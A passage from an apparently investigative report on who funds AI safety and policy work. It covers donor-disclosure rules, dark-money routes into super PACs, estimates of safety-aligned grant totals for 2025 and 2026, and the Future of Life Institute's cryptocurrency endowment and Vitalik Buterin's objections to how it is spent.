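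The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires much fuller reports, but only from people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign government, organisation or person. Moskovitz and Tuna are Americans who give through American organisations, so the Act does not cover their grantees. Tallinn, an Estonian, could count as a foreign principal, but a group he funds would be his agent only if it acted at his request or under his direction or control.

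### Three routes for one dollar

If a donor who wants stricter AI laws gives money to a private foundation, which then grants it to a think tank, the foundation's public return lists both the donor and the think tank. But with an extension, a foundation may file more than ten months after its year ends, so the public may not learn of a grant made in January 2026 until November 2027.

When a donor gives to a think tank through a donor-advised fund, the public tax returns don't name the donor. The fund's return shows its payment to the think tank, and the public copy of the think tank's return doesn't name its donors. When a foundation gives this way, the public can see its payment to the fund but can't trace the money from there to the think tank.

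A donor might want to help elect a sympathetic candidate. If they give directly to a super PAC, their name and employer appear in an FEC report, often within a few months. But they can instead give to a 501(c)(4) non-profit, which then gives the money to the super PAC. The super PAC reports the non-profit as its donor, and the non-profit doesn't disclose its own donors, so voters who look up who funded the super PAC's advertisements find only the non-profit's name.

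### Public First Action's unnamed donors

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), has used this last route. It is the parent of three super PACs: Public First, Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action early in 2026, and most news outlets assumed the money would pay for election advertisements. In April, Transformer learned that Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

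It was still unclear who had paid for the advertisements. By the end of March, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that none of this money could be Anthropic's, so it must have come from donors whom the group has not named. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page that tracks FEC records, supports this figure. It lists transfers from the group totaling $5.55 million by that date, and another $3 million in April. Transformer also had little reason to exaggerate, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is on the same side of the debate as Public First Action.

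Citation Needed nevertheless describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder and credits it with giving $3,154,900 to the super PACs. That figure equals the sum of personal gifts from six people who work there. The largest was $1 million from Dario Amodei, which *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) also reports. FEC reports list each donor's employer, which makes it easy to mistake employees' money for the company's.

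Still, the company's restricted gift may have helped with elections indirectly. If a 501(c)(4) must keep election work below half of its spending, using Anthropic's $20 million for public education would let Public First Action spend nearly $20 million from other donors on elections. Public education and election work can also be hard to tell apart. One of the group's advertisements told viewers that New Jersey needed leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. Because it did not tell anyone how to vote, it may not count as political activity under IRS rules.

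In June, Public First Action also hid its own name from voters by giving $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a super PAC that works to elect Latinos. Latino Victory Fund spent $1 million on advertisements for Manny Rutinel in a Democratic primary in Colorado and $1 million against his opponent. It did not have to report the gift until July, after Rutinel had won. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* revealed the payment the day after the vote. Public First's spokesperson confirmed it and said Latino Victory Fund had chosen the advertisements.

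None of this was illegal. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours stricter election rules, told Transformer that PACs relatively rarely route money through another PAC with its own electoral history. Secret donors are common, though. Non-profits that keep their donors secret put $1.4 billion into the 2026 midterms, more than six times the 2018 figure (Legum, *$1.4 billion in dark money*, 2026). By the beginning of July, Public First Action had given its super PACs a little over $11 million, less than 1% of that. One of the super PACs' named donors, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) to keep some donors' names private "seems pretty standard". He's right, but Public First Action puts "Accountability and Transparency" at the top of its list of AI policy issues, so it's fair to expect more of it than of other groups.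 It says it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Its tax return should eventually confirm the total, but it won't name the donors.

Groups on the other side also have unnamed donors. Leading the Future, the industry-backed super PAC, discloses all its donors, but it helps fund Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for light federal regulation and doesn't have to name its other backers. Innovation Council Action, which promotes the Trump administration's AI agenda, is also a 501(c)(4). It announced a $100 million budget in March 2026, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?*, published almost three months later, found no spending. As of April, Public First Action was passing money to super PACs, but Build American AI and Innovation Council Action were not.

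A named donor can also be misleading. The AI company Perplexity cannot give to super PACs because it is a government contractor, but its separate entity, Perplex AI, gave Leading the Future $100,000. A super PAC that names its donors can still obscure where the money goes. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC about two affiliates of Leading the Future. Each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware companies registered on the same day, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). The center argues that the companies hide who makes the advertisements.

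The FEC has not ruled on that complaint because it needs four commissioners to act and has only two. It still collects and publishes reports, but it has not resolved an enforcement case since May 2025. In the twelve months before that it closed 180 cases, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that the backlog now exceeds 300 cases, nearly a third of which are close to the five-year limit for bringing a case. On 1 December a Senate committee sent two nominees to the full Senate, and if they are confirmed the commission could rule on cases again. Until then, disclosure depends largely on groups' willingness to follow the rules.

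### The case for donor privacy

Anonymous giving has a respectable legal history. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list. Members whose names had previously been made public had lost their jobs and been threatened with violence.

The Court applied similar reasoning to large donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California made charities that raised money in the state give its attorney general the same list of large donors, Schedule B, that they sent to the IRS. It promised to keep the lists confidential, but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them on its website. A Christian legal charity and a foundation with ties to the conservative industrialist Charles Koch sued, and won by six votes to three. California argued that the lists helped it catch fraud. The majority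 replied that investigators had hardly ever used them for this, so the state had no good reason to demand them from every charity in advance. The dissenters objected that most donors had not shown they faced any danger.

The decision did not stop the IRS from collecting Schedule B. It also did not affect election disclosure requirements, which eight of the nine justices had upheld in *Citizens United* (2010), the case better known for allowing unlimited corporate spending on elections.

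Donors to AI groups have some reason to want anonymity. A White House memo has attacked effective altruists by name, and an engineer who supports stricter rules may have an employer who opposes them. These risks are a good reason to protect the privacy of someone who gives a few thousand dollars to a think tank. They are a much weaker reason when someone spends millions on legislative elections, because voters need to know who paid for an advertisement to judge how far to trust it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calls for stronger transparency rules for this reason. Publicity evidently doesn't deter every donor, since Amodei and his colleagues gave to the super PACs under their own names.

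### What funders publish by choice

Some funders disclose more than they have to. Coefficient Giving keeps a public database of the recipient, size, date and subject of its grants, although no law requires this of an organisation that recommends grants for others to pay. The database is usually quicker than a tax return, and it shows that Coefficient Giving was behind a grant, which the payer's return may not. Weiss-Blatt took many of her figures from funders' own websites, so this openness made Coefficient Giving easier to attack than a funder that made the same grants but published nothing.

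Coefficient Giving leaves some grants out of its database. How easily outsiders can find these depends on who paid. If the couple's foundation did, the grant will appear in its Form 990-PF, which anyone can compare with the database. If the money came from a donor-advised fund, the fund's return will show the payment but not that Coefficient Giving recommended it. A think tank's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that it got no money on Coefficient Giving's advice. The database also wouldn't show Moskovitz's personal political donations. A donation to a candidate or a super PAC would be in the FEC's records, but one to a 501(c)(4) might not appear anywhere.

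## How much money there is: grant databases and estimates

Safety-aligned funders gave roughly half a billion dollars to AI work in 2025 and may promise more than three times as much in 2026. Most of this money probably pays for technical research and training rather than policy. Both claims depend on what is counted, which is why published totals range from a few hundred million dollars to almost six billion.

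### Where the figures come from

Estimates can draw on four kinds of record. Coefficient Giving's database shows what it has promised to each grantee. Foundations' tax returns show what they paid, but come out a year or more later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes every grant from each round, so its $34 million for 2025 is easy to check, though Tallinn also gives outside the rounds. Members of the AI safety community compile tallies from these records, announcements, job advertisements and some guesswork.

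The Horizon Institute, which places fellows in government, shows what each record can miss. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to tax-return data collected by Granted AI. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists the largest payments to Horizon in 2024 as $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, both of which manage donor-advised funds. Someone who read only Good Ventures' returns might think that Horizon had lost its main funder. The same donors may have been behind the money in both years, since Coefficient Giving sometimes pays through outside charities, but the returns don't show whether they were. National Philanthropic Trust gave the purpose of its grant as "HEALTH", so a search for AI grants would miss it.

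Adding up what grantees receive creates a different problem, because some grantees also fund others. FAR.AI, a technical research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET has received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy. Adding FAR.AI's income to CSET's could therefore count the same dollars twice, so it is safer to add up what funders give.

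### Adding up the funders

A community tally from August 2026 does this for eleven funders. Its figures, in millions of dollars, cover only AI safety, or are meant to:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
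| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | no figure |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | no figure |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

Some of these funders pass on money from others, so the totals may count some of it twice. For example, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes grants through Manifund, and Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot. But the funders that might be doing this are small. If every dollar from the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund had come from another funder in the table, the 2025 total would fall by only $19 million, to $535 million. Removing Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot in the same way would leave $1.75 billion for 2026.

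The choice of figure for Coefficient Giving affects the total more. The tally's compiler got $400 million by adding up 226 public grants from two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, is $351 million. Using that figure and removing the possible double counting lowers the total to $486 million. A reasonable range for 2025 is therefore $490 million to $550 million. This range excludes unpublished grants and the Future of Life Institute, which the tally does not list.

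The 2026 column is much less reliable. Longview's published total rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, and the compiler doubled that increase to estimate the full year. If the increase included one or two unusually large gifts, the estimate is far too high. Macroscopic's $100 million comes from a job advertisement that described its plans for the year, and Macroscopic also funds animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million in relevant grants, which the compiler raised to $250 million for the full year. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its grants are for biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Critics of the "doomer-industrial complex" probably don't have this money in mind, so a total meant to test their claims should leave it out. That would make the 2026 figure about $1.5 billion.

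### Coefficient Giving's billion

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion makes up more than half of the 2026 total, but at first sight it conflicts with the organisation's other figures. Berger told Smith in late August that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. In July it had raised its commitment for GiveWell's grants to $1 billion, and it had also promised over $150 million for work on pandemics and other biological risks. That leaves at most $850 million for AI, before counting farm animals, housing and everything else it funds.

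Yet Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI this year. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Berger gave the $2 billion figure before that month was over, so it may have been too low. He may also have meant money that grantees would receive in 2026, while the AI figure includes money promised for later years. The health money may also be spread over several years. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) calls it a "near-term funding commitment" but does not say how much will be paid this year, although TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* counts all of it towards the $2 billion.

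A year's funding total can differ greatly depending on whether it counts promises or payments. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, a group that tracks progress in AI, with $68 million over three years. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, about a third of that sum. A count of commitments would assign the full $68 million to 2026. Redwood Research's latest grant, of more than $70 million, is also meant to cover more than one year, in this case two.

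Plans have also changed quickly. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase "dramatically" in 2026, because staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could use more money later. By the autumn the expected total had almost tripled. Part of the increase came from faster decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator, and a $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman went through 12 days after the first conversation. The $1 billion is therefore believable as a total of promises, but grantees will have less than that to spend in 2026.

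### How much of it is policy work

None of these totals separates grants for policy work from grants for technical research. A workable rule is to count a grant as policy work if its stated purpose is to study, propose or explain government action on AI, or to train and place people who will do that work. Grants to build or test AI systems don't count, even if officials later use the results.

Open Philanthropy once used a looser rule. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists every grant it had made at least partly in the hope of improving AI governance, including grants for scholarships and career advice. The list helps readers understand the funder's motives, but a rule based on motives could include almost anything, even a laboratory experiment that appeals to a funder partly because it could persuade a senator.

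Under the stricter rule, CSET counts as policy work. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records the five-year, $55 million grant that launched it in 2019. Good Ventures lists another $8 million for general support, and CSET reported a third grant of $42 million that would sustain it through 2025. Horizon also counts because it exists to place fellows in policy jobs. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counts too, and Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* lists its grant of $11.5 million over two years.

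RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government, is harder to classify. Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who had earlier led CSET, decide how to spend most of its gifts to RAND. The largest policy gift was $10.5 million in October 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* divides it among a technology policy training programme, a research fund for policymakers, a graduate school and a centre for the study of China. Good Ventures also lists a gift of $5.5 million for similar training and research, and its pages for 2024 and 2025 each list another of $2.5 million. Open Philanthropy gave a further $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. These five gifts total $27 million and are mostly for policy work, though not all of it is about AI.

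Of two other gifts to RAND, one fails the rule and the other barely meets it. Open Philanthropy gave $14 million for biosecurity, which has its own budget. Longterm Wiki (2026) also lists $10 million over three years to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and share the findings. This work is technical, but governments are an obvious audience for it. A critic who counted all the money given to RAND would get $51 million, almost twice the amount for policy.

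Spreading the grants over the years they were meant to cover gives a rough annual figure:

| Grantee | Amount | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $105 million | 2019–2025 | $15 million |
| Horizon Institute | $11.8 million | 2023 | $11.8 million |
| RAND, policy gifts only | $27 million | about three years | $9 million |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million | two years | $5.8 million |
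| Total | | | about $42 million |

The periods don't match exactly, and the count leaves out many smaller groups and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Open Philanthropy also listed among its governance grantees. So $40 million a year is a cautious lower limit for the policy work that Coefficient Giving supports.

Berger's letter puts technical AI safety at $157 million in 2025. Subtracting that from the $351 million total leaves $194 million as an upper limit for policy. Policy funding was certainly lower, because the $194 million also includes security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and helping them enter the field. MATS, for instance, prepares cohorts of about 100 people for careers in AI safety, and many of them go on to safety jobs at AI companies.

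So Coefficient Giving probably made between $40 million and $190 million in policy grants in 2025, or between a tenth and a little over half of its AI giving. The lower half of the range is more likely. Coefficient Giving describes the $351 million as covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and doesn't mention policy, so it may have left policy out. If it did, policy grants could account for some of the $49 million gap between its total and the community tally, which would also suggest a figure near the bottom of the range. If the other funders spent similar shares on policy, the whole field spent between $50 million and $300 million on it in 2025.

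Policy's share of the funding may well fall in 2026, even if the amount rises. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will study how to make AI systems do what people intend. That grant and the ones to Redwood and Tsimerman total $240 million, all for technical work. Coefficient Giving has also hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, so it evidently still plans to give policy attention. But the $1 billion that some people cite as a lobbying budget includes a great deal of money for mathematics and computer time.

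### How the critics reached their totals

Weiss-Blatt's first total was $500 million, and in Techdirt she named the funders as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX's Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The total was a fair measure of funding for the whole field, including research and training, but it averaged only about $50 million a year. Funders now give as much in one year as she found in almost ten, so her old figure may now make the field look smaller than it is.

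Her article also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said the money could have saved 100,000 lives if donors had spent it on malaria. That works out at $5,000 a life. Berger credits Coefficient Giving's health grants with saving more than 100,000 lives, so Moskovitz and Tuna could reply that they paid for both, though the AI money could still have saved more lives.

Weiss-Blatt's totals above $1 billion also include the Future of Life Institute's $665 million, nearly all of it from the cryptocurrency gift. Her earlier totals counted grants that funders had made to others, whereas this was money that one organisation had received. Including it makes sense when measuring the field's resources but is misleading when measuring what the field has spent. If the institute later passes the money on, a careless researcher could count it twice.

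A far larger figure appeared in 2026. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed that a network of donors centred on Coefficient Giving had already spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. The Post presented this as money spent by "doomers". The AI grants on record come to much less. Weiss-Blatt's total was $1.6 billion by the end of 2024. Adding $550 million for 2025 and the whole tally for 2026 gives less than $4 billion, and some of that is for future years. Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion across all its causes since it started, so the $5.9 billion probably includes grants for causes other than AI, such as malaria nets, vaccines and hen welfare.

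Other figures are too low. Longterm Wiki repeats a January 2025 estimate that Open Philanthropy spent $336 million on AI safety between 2017 and 2024, about 12% of its giving. That can't include all its AI grants. Coefficient Giving now says it committed $168 million in 2024, which would leave only $168 million for the previous seven years. Grants of $105 million to CSET, $30 million to OpenAI, $10.5 million to RAND and $11.8 million to Horizon would use up nearly all of that. The estimate was probably based on a narrower definition of AI safety that left out much of the policy work. The 12% figure is also out of date, since AI made up about a third of Coefficient Giving's total in 2025 and may reach half in 2026.

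### Humanity AI and the fortunes to come

Philanthropic money for AI policy also comes from donors with concerns other than AI safety. Humanity AI, the fund set up by ten foundations, has a budget of $500 million over five years. That is $100 million a year, around a fifth of what safety-aligned funders gave in 2025. The gap seems smaller for policy and public debate, because little of Humanity AI's money is likely to go to laboratory research. Its budget for this work could even exceed what Coefficient Giving spends on AI policy.

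Humanity AI has been slow to spend so far. The Ford Foundation announced $8 million for the first grantees and another $10 million for an open call for applications. Together, these are less than 4% of the five-year total. Most of the first grants were for $500,000. The largest, $3 million, is for a project that will start by holding discussions about AI in libraries. The foundations may also be making related grants of their own, which these pooled figures wouldn't include.

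Whether to count Humanity AI in the safety-aligned total depends on where one draws the line between AI safety and AI ethics, which is easier to do for funders than for subjects. Campos and Schiff distinguish the philanthropic sector concerned with extreme risks from the older field of AI ethics, which has focused on bias, transparency and power. But they note that people in both may care about privacy, manipulation, lost jobs and independent audits, so a grant for independent audits could belong in either total. Because Weiss-Blatt's figures exclude nearer-term concerns, a comparison with them has to leave out Humanity AI.

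Much larger sums may soon be available. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Spending a tenth of that each year would release $37 billion, which Berger rounded to $40 billion. He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations, though it would still be less than a tenth of all US philanthropy. Pirate Wires' forecast of "well over $100 billion" is also for the total available to donors, not for annual spending. At the same rate, $100 billion would release $10 billion a year.

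The estimate depends as much on how fast donors give as on the size of their fortunes. US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year. At that rate, donors would give $18.5 billion a year, half of Ransohoff's figure. TNW reports that she thought the total could approach $100 billion a year if the companies' valuations doubled and donors gave faster. Much of the wealth depends on AI companies' share prices, and the pledges include no schedule for spending the money.

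Nobody knows how much of it will go to AI policy. Even 1% of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, more than the highest estimate of what the whole safety-aligned field spent on policy in 2025. Many of the new donors may prefer to fund health, science or local universities. When Smith asked how large Coefficient Giving might become, Berger said "we have basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

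## The Future of Life Institute and its cryptocurrency gift

Unlike most AI policy groups, which depend on grants that they have to renew every few years, the Future of Life Institute got nearly all its money from one man in one year and has barely had to raise any since. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded it in 2014 with Tallinn and three others. Its tax returns, collected on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, show total contributions of only $13.5 million from 2014 to 2020. Elon Musk paid for its first programme of research grants, and Open Philanthropy gave it $1.9 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. It raised $482,000 in 2020, when it reported no salaries, and took in $670.5 million in 2021.

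### Half of a joke currency

Shiba Inu is a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency that began more or less as a joke and is named after a breed of dog. Its anonymous creator, Ryoshi, gave half of all the coins to Vitalik Buterin in August 2020. Fortune (2021) reported that Ryoshi believed the currency would grow as long as Buterin did not sell. Buterin had not asked for the coins. The gift also served as publicity, because promoters could tell buyers that the co-founder of Ethereum owned half the supply.

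The price soared in the spring of 2021, and at its peak Buterin's holdings of Shiba Inu and similar coins were worth about $13 billion on paper, according to *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, a post on the effective altruism movement's forum. The post credits some members of the movement with persuading him to give much of this away. Buterin thought the bubble would soon burst. He exchanged some of the coins for ether, Ethereum's own currency, and donated that to several causes. He then gave half of his remaining Shiba Inu coins to a Covid relief fund for India and half to the institute, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*.

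The paper value of such a gift is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, but that price may come from a trade of a few hundred dollars. Someone who tries to sell a tenth of all the coins soon runs out of buyers at that price and has to accept less, and other owners who see the sale coming may sell first. The Indian fund received a tenth of all the coins. After Buterin donated them, the price fell by 33%, which left the whole currency worth $7.6 billion and reduced the paper value of the fund's coins from about $1.1 billion to $760 million.

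A US charity normally records a donated asset at its market value on the day it arrives, then reports a gain or loss when it sells the asset. The institute's $670.5 million in contributions for 2021 therefore includes the coins at their value on arrival, and the $665 million figure that Weiss-Blatt and others give for the gift fits the tax return well. The institute also lost $123.6 million on asset sales that year. If all of that loss was on the coins, their sale brought in about $540 million.

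Buterin puts the proceeds at around $500 million. He had assumed the institute could sell only $10 million to $25 million worth, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires*. The largest single gift in AI advocacy was at least twenty times the size he expected, so it is poor evidence that he set out to build a political war chest.

### Where the money went

By the end of 2022, almost none of it was left on the institute's own books. The tax returns and the accounts that the Future of Life Institute filed with the German parliament's lobby register show what happened to it:

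| Use | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Losses on sales of assets, 2021 | 123.6 |
| All spending, 2021 | 16.1 |
| Investment losses, 2022 | 150.8 |
| Grants to other charities, 2022 | 372.7 |
| Other spending, 2022 | 6.3 |
| Left at the end of 2022 | 11.6 |

The lines add up to slightly more than the year's contributions because the institute also had some savings and investment income. Falling prices cost it $274 million over the two years, about two-fifths of the income it had recorded.

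The $372.7 million in grants is the hardest part to trace because the accounts give the total but not the recipients. One recipient was very likely the Future of Life Foundation, an affiliated body that starts new organisations. It received $25 million in 2022, according to Cause IQ, a database of non-profits. Much of the rest probably went to related bodies that hold it for the institute's future use. The institute had net assets of only $1.2 million at the end of 2023, but it spent $17.4 million the next year and said its endowment had covered nearly all of this. The endowment must therefore belong to another organisation.

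The money probably comes back to the Future of Life Institute as donated investments. The institute's *Audited Financial Statements* show $21.05 million of these in 2024. Without them, its contributions for the year come to about $87,000, close to the $85,000 it reports from individual and new donors. A related organisation has also paid Tegmark's salary since 2023.

Because of this arrangement, someone who saw only the Future of Life Institute's tax return for 2024 might wrongly think it had found a generous new donor. The return shows revenue of $21.3 million, while the institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) gives its "total income" for the year as about $85,000.

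Its spending since then is clearer. In millions of dollars, rounded:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other charities | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Staff | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Media and marketing | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Everything else | 3.6 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| Total | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

The 2025 column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, and the other two from the audited statements.

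The largest grants the institute highlighted for 2024 were $1.85 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new body that promotes research and tries to shape policy, and $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists, to study how AI affects nuclear weapons, biology and cyber security. Smaller grants went to an economist at the University of Virginia, a fund for reporting on AI, and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Ten researchers got $15,000 each to examine what AI might do for poverty, health, energy and the climate. The institute's fellowships named after Buterin pay tuition, a stipend and research costs for doctoral students in AI safety, and also support postdoctoral researchers. It chose only four new fellows in 2024. Technical research gets a much smaller share of the institute's funding than of Coefficient Giving's.

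### From open letters to advertisements

The institute is best known for an open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it. No laboratory paused, but the letter made the danger of advanced AI front-page news. The institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) puts the letter first in its account of a "watershed" year.

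The letter can't have cost much, since the institute spent less than $1 million on marketing and communications in all of 2023. It probably owed most of its success to famous signatories and to the arrival of ChatGPT four months earlier. Buterin's gift mattered less directly, by paying for a permanent staff who could follow up with legislators after the letter drew attention.

In 2024 the institute's main American project was SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The institute also campaigned against deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people) with allies that included ControlAI, Encode and the National Organization for Women. It says this coalition also helped in the fight over SB 1047 and in the Senate's debates on whether federal law should override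 state AI laws. That year it gave Encode $250,000 in general support, so one member of the coalition was funding another. Advocacy groups often fund their allies, and general support does not oblige Encode to agree with the institute. But a legislator who counted the coalition's members to judge its breadth would have overestimated how many were independent.

In October 2025 the institute organised a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such a system could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement's preamble mentions lost jobs, lost freedoms and human extinction. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists signatories from Geoffrey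 Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and says Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck were included to reach Trump's supporters.

In February 2026, the institute ran an $8 million American advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human" (Combs, 2026, *'Protect what's human'*). One 60-second video is about whether children will still grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. Another is a tribute to the hands that built America and ends with a call to regulate AI. Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign.

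An organisation whose stated mission is to prevent "extreme large-scale risks" was therefore advertising mainly about family life and work, as researchers on public messaging had advised safety groups to do. The institute had mentioned extinction in a widely reported public statement four months earlier, so it was hardly hiding its main concern, though a critic could call the advertising a disguise. The better criticism is that the institute may be tempted to claim that voters who support regulation because of worries about chatbots and children have also endorsed a ban on superintelligence, which they have not.

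*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. These organisations have their own members and money, so their support is better evidence of a broad coalition than support from groups with a common funder would be.

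The $8 million campaign alone cost more than all the institute's media and outreach work in 2025. It also far exceeds the 501(h) limit on a charity's lobbying spending, but the advertisements probably don't count as lobbying, because "regulate AI" does not refer to any particular bill. The institute's policy programme cost $5.3 million in 2024, but this covers both research and advocacy, in Washington, Brussels and elsewhere, so its direct lobbying of American legislators must have cost much less.

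### Buterin's objections

On 13 March 2026 Buterin wrote in a long post on X that his gift did not mean he agreed with the institute's current work. He said the plan it showed him in 2021 had covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out the truth, but that it had since turned to cultural and political action. By his account, the institute said it had changed because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, was approaching, and because it needed to counter the AI companies' lobbying money. He had raised his concerns privately on "several occasions" before posting, according to CoinDesk (2026).

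Buterin's main worry is that well-funded political campaigns can produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", even when nobody intends it. His example is biosecurity. The institute wants AI models and DNA-making machines to refuse dangerous requests, but people can find ways around such safeguards. He fears each failure would lead to a harsher rule, first a ban on open-source AI and then government backing for one trusted company to dominate the world. He would rather fund technology that helps people defend themselves, and has recently put about $40 million into secure hardware and related work.

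Buterin is right that safeguards in AI models are often easy to evade. The later steps of his argument are more speculative, and the institute's best-known proposal counts against them, since a ban on superintelligence would stop a trusted company along with all the others. Buterin also praised the Pro-Human declaration for bringing together conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and welcomed the institute's research on preventing concentrations of power.

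The institute's records partly support his complaint that it changed direction. In 2024 it was still working on autonomous weapons and funding research on nuclear risk. But its media spending tripled in 2025, and all four recent projects on its home page are about AI. Grants still made up 58% of its spending that year, so how political it has become depends a good deal on what the recipients do with the money. CoinDesk exaggerated in saying that the institute is "deploying hundreds of millions of dollars", since it spent $80 million in the three years to 2025.

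### Independence from donors

The institute says Buterin has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. Such claims are usually hard to check, but his public complaint is good evidence for this one, because an organisation that took orders from its largest donor would not have spent his money on campaigns he had privately objected to.

An older version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* said donors did not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn", a donor who has been on the board since the beginning. The current version says he takes part as one of five directors, under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

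The institute still credits Musk with paying for its first grants. It now refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build AGI, naming Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. The rule is stricter than those of many advocacy groups, but it applies to gifts from companies and does not bar directors who have invested in them, as Tallinn did in Anthropic.

The institute also stresses that it has received more than 1,800 donations from a wide range of donors. But Buterin's coins made up about 97% of the total value of what it received up to 2024, excluding what appear to be payments from its own endowment.

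An endowment protects a group from donors who might want it to soften its views, and the institute can criticise every AI company without losing a grant. But an endowment also removes a check on the group. A think tank that depends on Coefficient Giving has to persuade an investigator that its last grant did some good, and a membership group has to keep its members. Buterin gave without conditions, so when he later disagreed with the institute, he could complain in public but could not withhold further payments. New and individual donors could withhold theirs, but they supplied only about 0.5% of the 2024 budget. The board also provides little outside oversight, because its five members are the same five people named on the institute's first tax return.

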